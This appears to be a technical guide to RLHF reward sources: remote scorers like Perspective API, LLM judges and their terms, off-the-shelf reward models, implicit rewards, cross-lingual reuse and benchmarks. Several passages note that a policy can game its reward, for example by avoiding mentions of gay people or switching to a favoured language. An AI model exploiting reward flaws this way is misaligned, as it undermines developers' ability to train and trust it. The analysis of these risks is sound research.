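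Even the 64% figure is unreliable, because the outcome of a single run depends heavily on chance. In the same set of experiments, a policy trained with 60,000 labels lost to one trained with 30,000 on Reddit posts, by 60% to 40%. The equivalent remedy for a classifier is to have people label samples of the policy's text as positive or negative, or toxic or acceptable, and add them to the training data. To do this, the developer needs access to the classifier's weights, or enough of the original data to train a replacement.

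## What happens when the reward comes from a service that the trainer cannot inspect?

The policy gradient uses only the reward model's scores, so a developer can train a policy against a reward model that only its owner can inspect. This lets developers rent a reward model over the network instead of building one. But the owner of such a *black-box service* can change the scores without telling anyone, or shut the service down while other people's projects still depend on it.

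### The training loop with a remote scorer

The service may be a specialized classifier or an LLM judge. The best-known classifier is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to rate the toxicity of online comments. One step of training against either kind goes like this:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts on the developer's own machines.
2. A program sends each response to the service. Perspective needs only the text. An LLM judge also needs the prompt and grading instructions, and sometimes a reference answer.
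3. The service returns a score. Perspective returns a number between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for other attributes such as insult and threat. A judge usually returns text, and the program has to find the grade in it.
4. The program turns the score into a reward, subtracts the KL penalty and updates the policy. The penalty depends only on the policy and its starting model, so the developer can compute it locally.

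Perspective is free and responds in about 100 milliseconds, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). At that speed, scoring the two million responses from Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 experiment one at a time would take about 56 hours. With 100 parallel requests it would take about half an hour, if the developer's quota allowed that many. An LLM judge is usually slower, and each call costs money. At one cent per call, roughly what Banerjee and colleagues paid for a machine-labeled pair, two million scores would cost $20,000.

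Calls to the service can also fail. Suppose the policy writes four equally good responses, the service scores three of them 0.8, and the fourth call times out. If the program records the missing score as zero, GRPO gives the first three responses advantages of 0.58 and the fourth −1.73, so a network fault trains the policy to avoid a good answer. The program should send the request again or leave that response out of the group.

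An LLM judge may refuse to grade harmful text. If the training program drops every response the judge refuses to grade, the policy never gets a low reward for some of its worst responses. OpenAI's interface for running graders reports refusals, server errors and unreadable grades separately, so a program can treat them differently.

Sometimes a service returns a normal-looking score after processing only part of a text. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, and Hartmann and colleagues note that the published documentation did not mention this limit. A policy trained on Perspective's scores would have received no penalty for anything after that point.

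### What the developer gives up, and what is left

Users of a black-box service can't keep a copy of the reward model, retrain it on the policy's latest outputs, or investigate strange scores, as a developer who has the model's weights can. For example, Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the cause was the annotators, their instructions or the comments they labeled.

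The developer can keep some control by storing every text with its score and the date. This saves few calls to the service in reinforcement learning, where nearly every response is new, but it saves more when several training runs reuse the same responses. A team that labels preference pairs for DPO needs each score only once, and later changes to the service can't affect the saved labels.

The developer can also detect an update, though not reverse it, by sending the same few hundred texts to the service every day and checking whether their scores change. An LLM judge may grade the same text differently from one call to the next, so the developer would need several grades per text to tell a real change from noise.

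The developer can get more complete protection by training a local model on the stored scores and using it as the reward. A similar approach worked nearly as well as the original classifier in Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment experiment. The local model stays the same until the developer changes it, and the developer can correct it with human labels on the policy's own text. Until it is corrected, it repeats the service's mistakes. The provider's terms may also forbid training such a model.

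### Perspective as a reward

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used Perspective to make GPT-2 large less toxic. Perspective supplied the whole reward apart from a KL penalty. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 snippets of web text that tend to make GPT-2 produce offensive continuations.

In one version of the experiment, the reward for a text was 1 minus its toxicity score. In the other, the team called the service after every sentence and rewarded the sentence by how much it lowered the toxicity score. If toxicity is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.6 after the second and 0.5 after the third, the sentences get rewards of −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1.

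Those three rewards add up to −0.5, while the reward for the whole text would be 0.5. If empty text counts as zero, the two totals always differ by 1, so both versions rank finished texts in the same order and differ only in which sentences get the credit or blame.

| Method | Toxicity, according to Perspective | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
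| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| Reinforcement learning, one score per text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Reinforcement learning, one score per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The toxicity figure is the highest score among four continuations of a prompt, averaged over all the test prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly the larger GPT-2 XL predicts the text, and a lower value usually means more fluent writing. GeDi and DExperts are earlier methods that steer a model's word choices during generation.

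Scoring each sentence reduced toxicity nearly twice as much as scoring the whole text, with almost no loss of fluency. Toxicity also fell in fewer training steps, but each step needed more calls to the service. A comparison at equal numbers of calls would be more useful to a developer who pays per call.

Perspective supplied both the reward and the toxicity scores in the table, so a lower score could mean that the policy became less offensive or that it learned to exploit Perspective's mistakes. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, so a policy that stopped mentioning gay people could improve on both the reward and the test. Hartmann and colleagues also cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

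The Qwen3Guard paper reduced this problem by testing its policy with a different guard model. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the independent measures covered fluency and variety. Those results make it unlikely that the policy was producing gibberish, but they don't show whether people would find its text less offensive. The comparison with DExperts isn't independent, because DExperts was trained with Perspective's scores as labels.

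### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without version numbers or a changelog. It announced updates in a group, but said it couldn't announce all of them there. Jigsaw had a good reason to retrain, since slurs and coded language change, but users had no way to keep the old version.

*RealToxicityPrompts* came with Perspective scores from 2020. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that scoring the same texts again with Perspective in February 2023 gave an average toxicity score 34% lower. The number of prompts counted as toxic, originally about 22,000, fell by 49%. Around 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 moved the other way. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 models on the toxicity test in HELM, a widely used set of language model benchmarks.

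A 34% drop would lower GPT-2's toxicity from 0.192 to about 0.127 without any training, slightly lower than Wu and colleagues achieved with one score per text. This is only a rough estimate, because the 34% comes from different texts. Still, a developer who compares a new policy's score with one published a few years earlier could mistake an update to Perspective for an improvement in the policy.

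If the provider updates the service during training, the effect depends on how the scores change. If every score falls by the same amount, GRPO is unaffected, but PPO's value model makes wrong predictions until it adjusts. If the update changes which responses score higher, the policy starts learning to favor different responses.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 29 used it to filter pretraining data, 83 tested it against other detectors or benchmarks, 50 used it for social science, and 18 were critiques. The review has no separate category for rewards, but its main objection applies to them too. Developers used Perspective to filter their training data and then to grade the resulting models, so the grades couldn't reveal what the filter had wrongly removed.

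The review also argues for tools that researchers own and govern themselves. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's failures are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it. Its closed competitors could be worse, but there is no comparable evidence about them.

### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It stopped taking requests for larger quotas in February 2026, and it isn't offering users direct help moving to a replacement.

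After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to repeat Wu and colleagues' training with the same reward. To preserve some of the scores, Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective to score 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026. The service doesn't report which version of its model is running, so they recorded the time of each request. A developer can use this archive to measure how closely a replacement's scores match Perspective's on these texts, but it can't provide scores for new text that a policy generates.

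The possible replacements also have problems. Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but users call it by a name ending in "latest", and OpenAI can change the model behind that name. Guard models with open weights, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, let users write their own definition of harm, but scores based on different definitions aren't comparable. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models with clear version numbers for new projects, and human labels for evaluation where possible.

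### General models as live graders

Many developers would rather get rewards from a general language model than from a toxicity classifier, because a general model can grade correctness, tone or almost anything else they can describe. The companies that own the strongest models don't always want them used this way.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese AI developers of using its model Claude to improve their own models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to one of the developers, DeepSeek. It said that some were grading tasks based on lists of criteria that "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning", while others collected examples of reasoning or produced alternative answers to politically sensitive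 questions. Anthropic did not say how many exchanges were for grading.

DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a Reuters report by Babu, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. The Chinese government responded to similar accusations in September, after a US advisory named DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another of the three companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Says US Accusations of AI Theft Are 'Groundless'* (2026). A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said the US claims had no legal basis and that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. Chen and Li (2026) quote the ministry at length in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry was responding to the advisory, not to Anthropic's specific claim about grading.

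In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert argues that 150,000 exchanges are very few for language model training and would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. A small team probably carried out the exchanges. Because of how the access was distributed, Lambert also considers it "extremely unlikely" that Claude was grading responses during a live training run.

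If all 150,000 exchanges were for grading, they would cover eight responses to each of about 19,000 prompts. That is enough for a small experiment, but not for training a leading model. *Constitutional AI* used only somewhat more machine-labeled comparisons than that to train its reward model, so DeepSeek could have used Claude's grades to train its own. Anthropic's description fits either that use or calling Claude for grades during training.

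Anthropic made larger claims in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It said DeepSeek was responsible for over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July, so Lambert's objection about scale no longer covers everything DeepSeek is accused of. But Anthropic describes this activity as collecting Claude's reasoning and answers, not as grading. It accuses two other Chinese companies, Zhipu and Xiaomi, of using Claude to judge outputs, but gives no separate count for either. The evidence for these claims comes mainly from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports US export controls on AI chips.

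Using a service to grade responses is also harder to classify as misuse than copying its answers, because the policy writes its own responses and gets back only scores. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, acknowledges in *Adversarial Distillation* that researchers increasingly use language models to grade other models. It is concerned about users who ask a model to explain its entire grading method and then train on the explanation, but adds that such requests can also have harmless purposes, which makes misuse difficult to detect. Even a plain request for a score may be worded the same way whether the score is for a benchmark or a reward.

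### What the providers' terms allow

A developer's right to train on a commercial model's grades depends on the contract. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which apply to consumers, prohibit using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI. They also prohibit extracting output automatically, so a developer may not run a training loop through a consumer account.

Business customers can automate their requests, but OpenAI's services agreement bars them from using output to develop competing models, "except for a Permitted Exception". Grades from a language model presumably count as output, so a company that trains a general chatbot on OpenAI's grades would need to fit within the exception. A company that trains a small model to sort its own support tickets runs less risk of breaching the agreement, since that model hardly competes with OpenAI.

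A local reward model trained on stored grades is a less obvious case, because it can't chat but a company might build it to train a chatbot that competes with OpenAI's. The company needs to check the definition of the exception before it collects the grades, because their influence is hard to remove from a reward model that has been trained on them.

Anthropic says the exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek in February violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. At the time, it did not offer commercial access to Claude in China, so the case is little evidence of how Anthropic would treat a paying customer in a supported country who used Claude as a grader.

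Lambert recalls that academics and open-model builders in the United States worried about these bans in 2022 and 2023. The worry faded during 2024, and by February 2026 no provider had acted against any of the smaller builders. A large commercial developer probably can't expect the same leniency.

### Hosted fine-tuning with built-in graders

Some providers offer hosted reinforcement fine-tuning, in which they run the whole training loop. The customer uploads prompts and defines a grader, and the provider trains one of its own models using the grades as the reward. The customer can use the tuned model but doesn't receive its weights.

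OpenAI offers graders that check for particular text, measure similarity to a reference answer, run a Python program, or ask another language model for a score. Grades range from 0 to 1, and customers can combine several graders. A customer who writes a Python grader can inspect every line of it. With a model grader, the customer writes the instructions but can't inspect the model.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide warns that the method won't help if the model already gets the minimum or maximum score on everything, since equal scores provide no training signal.

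A customer can't retrain OpenAI's grading model on the policy's outputs, but can revise the grader's instructions between rounds of training, after reading the highest-scoring responses and looking for ones that don't deserve their grades. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a hands-on test of the service, found that a model already tuned with reinforcement learning there can go through further rounds.

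Hosted services can also close, and OpenAI is deprecating its graders along with the evaluation and fine-tuning tools that use them. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* documentation listed OpenAI's o4-mini as generally available for reinforcement fine-tuning, with GPT-5 in private preview. Both models had dated versions, so customers at least knew which version they were tuning.

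Customers who have to leave a hosted service can take their prompts, Python graders and model grader instructions with them. The Python graders should give the same scores elsewhere, but a different language model may grade responses differently even with the same instructions. A customer who plans to move should therefore save a set of graded responses while the old model grader is still running.

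## How are off-the-shelf reward models reused?

An off-the-shelf reward model is one that somebody else trained and the user runs as released. Unlike the owner of a remote service, the publisher cannot change or withdraw the model once a team has downloaded it. Teams use these models to provide the reward in reinforcement learning, pick the best of several responses, choose pairs for DPO, and filter training data. All of these uses depend on giving the reward model text in the format it was trained on. Formatting mistakes are easy to miss because the model still returns a score.

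### From the policy's tokens to a score

A policy writes in token numbers, and different model families number their tokens differently. The same number may stand for "river" in one vocabulary and a fragment of computer code in another, so the policy's tokens are useless to a reward model from another family. Scoring a response takes five steps:

1. The training program converts the policy's tokens back into text. If the policy reasons before it answers, the developer decides whether to include the reasoning.
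2. The program puts the prompt and response into the reward model's own chat template, a text format with markers for where each speaker's turn starts and ends.
3. The reward model's tokenizer splits the result into tokens from the reward model's vocabulary.
4. The reward model reads the tokens and produces a score, normally at a marker that closes the response.
5. The program attaches the score to the tokens that the policy originally wrote.

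The program has to keep the original tokens that the policy sampled, because the policy update needs their probabilities. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* warns that turning tokens into text and back can give different tokens, for instance when a word that the policy wrote as two tokens comes back as one.

In verl, an open training framework, the reward model runs as a separate server. Ding explains in *Reward Loop* that the training program sends it the question and the response and requests the raw score instead of a probability. By default, the reward model shares hardware with the policy and must wait for the whole batch of responses to finish. If it has its own hardware, it can score each response as soon as that response is finished.

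### Faults that still return a number

The RewardBench benchmark team learned how fragile these steps are when a user reported that one reward model's agreement with the labels in UltraFeedback changed with batch size, which should make no difference. Agreement was 42.9% with one item at a time, 47.6% in batches of two and 48.0% in batches of three. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes several faults the team found while investigating.

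One bug was in the batching code for DeBERTa, an older language model that some reward models are built on. The team submitted five copies of the same text and got scores of −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57, with no warning or error. If these are Bradley-Terry scores, the widest gap implies a 68% chance that a labeler would prefer a response to an identical copy of itself.

Truncation caused a different problem with one Mistral-based reward model. When a text exceeds the maximum length, the tokenizer cuts off the end. This removed the closing marker where the model produces its score, and the tokenizer didn't put it back. Only long responses lose the marker, so during training the fault could push the policy towards longer or shorter answers for reasons unrelated to their quality.

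Texts in a batch must also have the same length, so the program pads the shorter ones. Many models use the same token for padding and for the closing marker, so the software can pick the wrong one. The team turned truncation off and moved the padding to the start of each text, which made the scores more stable.

For the model in the original complaint, using the wrong chat template reduced the average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected responses from about 0.16 to 0.09. Many released reward models also have more than one output, although an ordinary reward model needs only one. A user who reads the wrong output gets a meaningless score.

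A reward model's scores can vary even when everything is set up correctly, because of small numerical differences in how the hardware does the calculation. One well-implemented reward model matched 76.4% of the labels when it scored items singly and 77.6% in batches of 20, a difference of 11 pairs out of 985. According to Interconnects, an error of 1–3% is unavoidable and is likely to matter most for models that give good and bad responses similar scores.

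GRPO can magnify this noise. If the responses to a prompt are equally good and their scores differ only by rounding error, dividing by the standard deviation turns those differences into advantages of normal size. A team can catch the larger faults before training by scoring the same response alone and in a batch, and by reading the exact text that reaches the reward model, including any markers.

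### Rufus-Air: a released reward model in the last of eight stages

Amazon's Rufus-Air is a detailed public example of a full training recipe that uses a released reward model. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Rufus-Air*) trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, in eight stages. They began with supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and instruction following. Three more stages taught the model to use tools, write software and search the web. In the last stage, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B supplied the reward.

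The team added this stage because answers had grown longer during the earlier training without becoming more useful, and because no earlier stage had checked the final answer for harmful or incoherent content. No program can check whether an open-ended answer is helpful, so the team needed a learned reward.

Training against the reward model came last because a learned reward is more vulnerable to overoptimisation than a unit test, and this order limits how long the policy trains against it. The order doesn't protect what the model learned earlier, because every stage changes the same weights. Earlier experiments and the compute budget shaped the order, which Chang and colleagues present as one that worked, without claiming it is the best.

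The team used GRPO, with five responses to each of 768 prompts per step, and released the model from iteration 29. By then the reward model had scored about 111,000 responses. The policy ran on eight machines and the much smaller reward model on a ninth. The two models don't share a lineage, although Malik and colleagues had found that PPO works much better when the policy and reward model do.

#### The length penalty

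To discourage long answers, the team lowered the score of any response over a certain length, but only if the score was positive. A likely reason is that shrinking a negative score would reward length. A 20% cut lowers a score of 10 to 8 but raises a score of −10 to −8.

However, the zero point of a Bradley-Terry model is arbitrary, so whether a long response is penalized depends partly on where Skywork's training happened to put zero. On the prompts the team used, even the human-preferred responses in the original dataset averaged −4.23. The policy's own responses may well score higher, but any that score below zero receive no length penalty.

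#### Choosing the prompts

The team considered prompts from three public preference datasets. It removed pairs with missing, empty or otherwise broken responses, then scored the rest with the Skywork model.

| Dataset | Pairs kept | Average score, preferred | Average score, rejected | Average tokens, preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 1,055 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 439 |
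| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 79 |

Three attempts went badly:

- Training on all the HH-RLHF prompts, before the team removed the broken examples, made the model noticeably worse at other tasks, especially coding and following instructions.
- With HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following declined. Its prompts are more varied and complex, and the reward model couldn't score the policy's answers to them reliably.
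- Prompts about following instructions or using tools didn't suit this stage, because the reward model couldn't tell whether an answer met a complicated set of constraints.

The team settled on the filtered HH-RLHF prompts. It did not train on any of the human labels from 2022, because the Skywork model scored new responses from the policy.

The HelpSteer3 result is surprising because the Skywork model's scores for preferred and rejected responses differed by 6.65 points on average in that dataset, the widest gap of the three datasets. A team choosing prompts from the table alone might have picked HelpSteer3. But a reward model can distinguish two stored responses, which often come from different models, and still rank five answers from the same policy poorly.

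#### What changed

Arena-Hard v2 is a set of difficult open-ended prompts. The figures are each model's win rates against an early version of GPT-4, with Claude Sonnet 4 judging the answers.

| | Before the last stage | After it | Official GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 83.1% | 89.1% | 55.0% |
| Creative writing | 38.6% | 53.0% | 60.3% |

The creative-writing score rose by 14.4 percentage points but remained below that of the official GLM-4.5-Air, which its developer trained from the same base. Chang and colleagues note that they haven't tried a reward model tuned for style. They don't report creative-writing scores for the earlier stages, so some of the gain may be recovery of ability lost during training on math, code and tools.

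The judge was a language model, and language models, with human guidance, also supplied most of the labels for Skywork's data. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect preferences that language models share. The team reports no run with a different reward model or without the length penalty, so the result can't show how much the reward model or the penalty contributed.

Other abilities mostly held up. In the team's checks during the last stage, scores rose from 80.0 to 80.7 on the instruction-following test IFBench and fell from 85.0 to 83.75 on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam. The score on the search test Seal-0 fell from 54.0 to 51.4, and the reward-model stage was the only training between those two measurements. That drop could be noise, but it is larger than the changes in the team's checks.

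### Selecting and labeling responses

Many teams want to use a reward model's scores without running it inside a training loop. With best-of-N sampling, they don't train the policy, but they must generate and score N responses for every answer. Using the reward model to create preference pairs for DPO moves this work to the training stage. For example, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, sampled four responses to each of 10,000 prompts and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

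Suppose the four scores are 3.1, 2.4, 2.2 and −0.5. The pair is the highest and lowest, 3.1 and −0.5, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 97% chance that a labeler would agree with the order. Pairing 2.4 with 2.2 would give only 55%. Choosing the extremes makes the label more likely to be right, but it also favors responses that the reward model has badly misjudged, because errors can make a score extreme.

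Developers can also train on the scores themselves. The team behind the open language model Apertus used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B to score a stored set of responses, then trained 8- and 70-billion-parameter policies on the results (*Apertus*, 2025). It used the reward model only for uncontroversial prompts, reasoning that people broadly agree about what makes those answers good. Scoring everything in advance lets a team inspect the scores before training and correct a template error without repeating an expensive run, but the responses don't change as the policy improves.

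Filtering uses the reward model to check existing labels. If the model scores a dataset's preferred response 1.2 and the rejected one 3.0, it gives the label only a 14% chance of being right, and the team can drop the pair or have it relabeled. Liu and colleagues used this kind of check to decide which of their millions of pairs needed new labels.

Filtering single responses by a fixed cutoff is riskier, because scores are only safe to compare between responses to the same prompt. In the Rufus-Air table, the rejected Arena responses average 12.08 and the preferred HH-RLHF responses average −4.23. A rule that kept everything scoring above zero would keep many of the rejected Arena responses and discard many of the preferred HH-RLHF ones.

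### A DPO-trained model as a reward model

A policy trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, using the score from the DPO loss, $\beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$. Researchers call this an *implicit* reward model, while a model with its own scoring layer is called an *explicit* reward model. Anyone who has the policy $\pi$ and its starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can compute the score without further training, but must run both models.

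Implicit reward models tend to be less accurate than explicit ones on unfamiliar text. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds after training them on the same preference data, using three base models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on new examples from the training dataset and in 95% of those on other datasets. On the other datasets, the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

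That difference carried over to the policy. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO, which gave it a 10.1% win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. After two more rounds of DPO on newly labeled responses, the win rate reached 13.9% when the explicit reward model chose the pairs and 11.1% when the implicit one did.

One suggested explanation is that an implicit reward model's task is harder because it has to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* using the problem of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model couldn't produce a single valid route, but it recognized them with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%.

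Their own explanation is that implicit reward models depend too much on the exact words. Suppose a policy can answer a question with "Yes", "Sure", "No" or "Nope", each with a probability of 25%. Training on a pair in which "Yes" beats "No" raises the logit of "Yes" (the number from which the model computes its probability) by 1 and lowers the logit of "No" by 1. The logits of "Sure" and "Nope" stay the same.

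| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit score at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 25% | 53% | 0.76 |
| No | 25% | 7% | −1.24 |
| Sure | 25% | 20% | −0.24 |
| Nope | 25% | 20% | −0.24 |

The implicit model now separates "Yes" from "No" by 2 points but scores "Sure" and "Nope" the same, so it has not learned to recognize agreement in general. An explicit reward model applies its scoring layer to the network's internal representation of the whole response. If that representation places "Sure" near "Yes" and "Nope" near "No", the explicit model also scores "Sure" above "Nope". Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for one-word answers, assuming that training leaves the internal representations unchanged.

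With longer answers, an implicit reward model can do worse than guessing. Researchers trained explicit and implicit models to prefer agreement over disagreement, using four fixed phrasings of agreement and four of disagreement, then tested them on reworded responses. The explicit models ranked all of the reworded pairs correctly, while the implicit models ranked about 2% correctly. Training the implicit models to reward one phrasing had lowered their scores for others with the same meaning.

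The difference was smaller with real preference data, which contains far more varied wording. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit models were still generally better on paraphrased or translated responses, but the implicit models did as well or better on math and code, which the training data wasn't chosen to cover. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the implicit models also did worse when they moved from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news. A change of subject may therefore hurt implicit models in some cases and not others. Both teams used models of at most 8 billion parameters.

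### Using a reward model in another language

Most preference data is in English, so a team training a policy in Turkish or Vietnamese may have no suitable reward model. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a team could use a reward model from another language. They trained reward models on human judgments in one language and used them, unchanged, on policies writing in another.

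The summarization experiments covered German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, which gives 30 ordered pairs of different languages. The chat experiments covered English, Spanish and Russian. The team used best-of-64 sampling for both tasks and PPO mainly for summaries, because PPO didn't work well on the chat data. It compared the results with those of a policy given only supervised fine-tuning in the target language, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

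The English reward model did better than the target language's own in all five other languages. These are win rates for summaries chosen with best-of-64 sampling and judged by Google's PaLM 2 model:

| Language of the summaries | Reward model in the same language | English reward model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3% | 56.4% |
| Spanish | 62.4% | 66.1% |
| Russian | 63.6% | 70.7% |
| Turkish | 60.4% | 67.2% |
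| Vietnamese | 58.0% | 63.1% |

Human judges, who covered only English and Spanish, gave similar results. For English summaries from models trained with PPO, the win rate was 61.4% with the English reward model and 66.2% with the Vietnamese one. For Spanish summaries, it was 62.7% with the Spanish reward model and 65.9% with the English one. In English chat, the Spanish reward model also did better than the English one (71.4% against 67.6%), but in Spanish chat the English reward model did worse than the Spanish one (52.0% against 56.4%). People judged 250 examples per combination for PPO and 100 for best-of-64, so each figure is uncertain by at least six percentage points. The human results are therefore good evidence that a reward model from another language helps, but weak evidence that it works better than one from the same language.

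Reusing a reward model across languages also failed in some cases. With best-of-64 sampling, the Vietnamese reward model lowered the quality of German summaries, with a win rate of 46.5%. But PPO with the same reward model produced German summaries with a win rate of 63.9%, according to the same judge. The language pair alone therefore doesn't determine whether a transfer works.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained in another language can work better than one in the policy's own language because it is harder for the policy to exploit. A Spanish reward model may have learned to favor particular Spanish words, which a Spanish policy can use more often to raise its score. A German policy rarely writes those words, so it gains nothing from the flaw. To test this explanation, the team predicted the reward models' scores from word counts alone. Word counts explained 65% of the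 variation when a reward model scored text in its own language and 63% when it scored text in another, a difference too small to show whether the explanation is right. Some of the English reward model's advantage may also come from its larger training set, which had 14,031 examples, while the others had fewer than 9,000 each.

The team also tried translating the preference data and training a reward model in the target language. This did slightly worse than reusing a reward model from another language, with an average win rate of 57.5% compared with 58.8%.

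### What later work found about other languages

Hong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with newer models. They trained some reward models on about 86,000 English pairs and others on machine translations of those pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. On a translated version of RewardBench, the English-trained models were 2.6 to 6.0 points more accurate on average than those trained in the target language.

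The Chinese results varied widely by task, which the averages don't show. With Llama as the base model, the English-trained reward model was 27 points better on reasoning and 14 points worse on ordinary chat. The team argues that training on English does less damage to what a multilingual base model already knows. But only the English data was original. The rest was machine-translated, and translation errors may also have made the other reward models worse, so the experiment doesn't show that English labels are better than labels from native speakers of other languages.

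The team used these reward models to choose DPO pairs for a Qwen policy. English-trained reward models did at least as well as target-language ones in all four languages. In Spanish, the policy's win rate rose 9.3 points over the untrained version. A language model judged those comparisons.

Released reward models are still less accurate outside English. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 90.4 on the English benchmark, 80.1 in Spanish and 69.6 in Chinese. A year later, *mR3* (2025) described weaker performance outside English as a general problem. *CroCo* (2026) found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the model used for Rufus-Air, beat earlier baselines on a multilingual benchmark. Performance on cultural questions is less predictable. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), the same Skywork model ranked anywhere from near the top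 to near the bottom, depending on the language and the test.

*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) offers a partial remedy for implicit reward models. It uses a DPO-trained model to score responses in another language but gives the model the instruction in English, which keeps at least half of the input close to the model's training data.

Average accuracy can also miss differences in how high a reward model scores each language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compared LLM judges and four released reward models on matching responses in 23 languages, and its title describes a bias towards languages with less training text. If a reward model gives every Swahili answer two extra points, GRPO is unaffected as long as all the responses to a prompt are in Swahili. But if the policy sometimes switches language, it can gain the extra points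 by answering in Swahili. A team that filters multilingual data with a single cutoff would also keep too much text in the favored languages. It can avoid this by ranking responses within each language and, where possible, within each prompt.

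## Do benchmark scores tell you which reward model to use?

A benchmark score is a good guide to which reward model will pick the best of several finished answers, but a much weaker guide to which one will train the best policy. In one set of experiments, training against the highest-scoring reward model barely improved the policy.

Teams rely on benchmarks because testing reward models directly is so expensive. It requires training a new language model with every candidate and then evaluating the results, as *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out. By contrast, running a benchmark on an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about eight minutes.

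### What a benchmark measures

A reward model benchmark consists of prompts with responses that its makers have already judged better or worse. The score is the share of prompts on which the reward model's scores match those judgments. On RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues, a match usually means scoring one right response above three wrong ones, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

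| Domain | Prompts | What the right response does |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the correct answer |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as a set of written criteria requires |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked, not a slightly different one |
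| Ties | 102 | Is one of several equally good answers |

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so the 102 prompts in Ties count as much as the 495 in Focus.

Unlike the others, Ties uses questions with several right answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and the reward model should score all of them above every wrong one. It also gets credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. If it gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.5 and "brown" 1.0, the gap is 1.5 and the spread is 0.5, so it earns that credit. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" would push a policy towards always answering "red".

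About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 come from real chatbot users and had not been published before. Many earlier benchmarks reused prompts from the tests that developers run on finished policies, so contamination could raise scores on both the benchmarks and those tests. Leading reward models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

### Picking one answer out of sixteen

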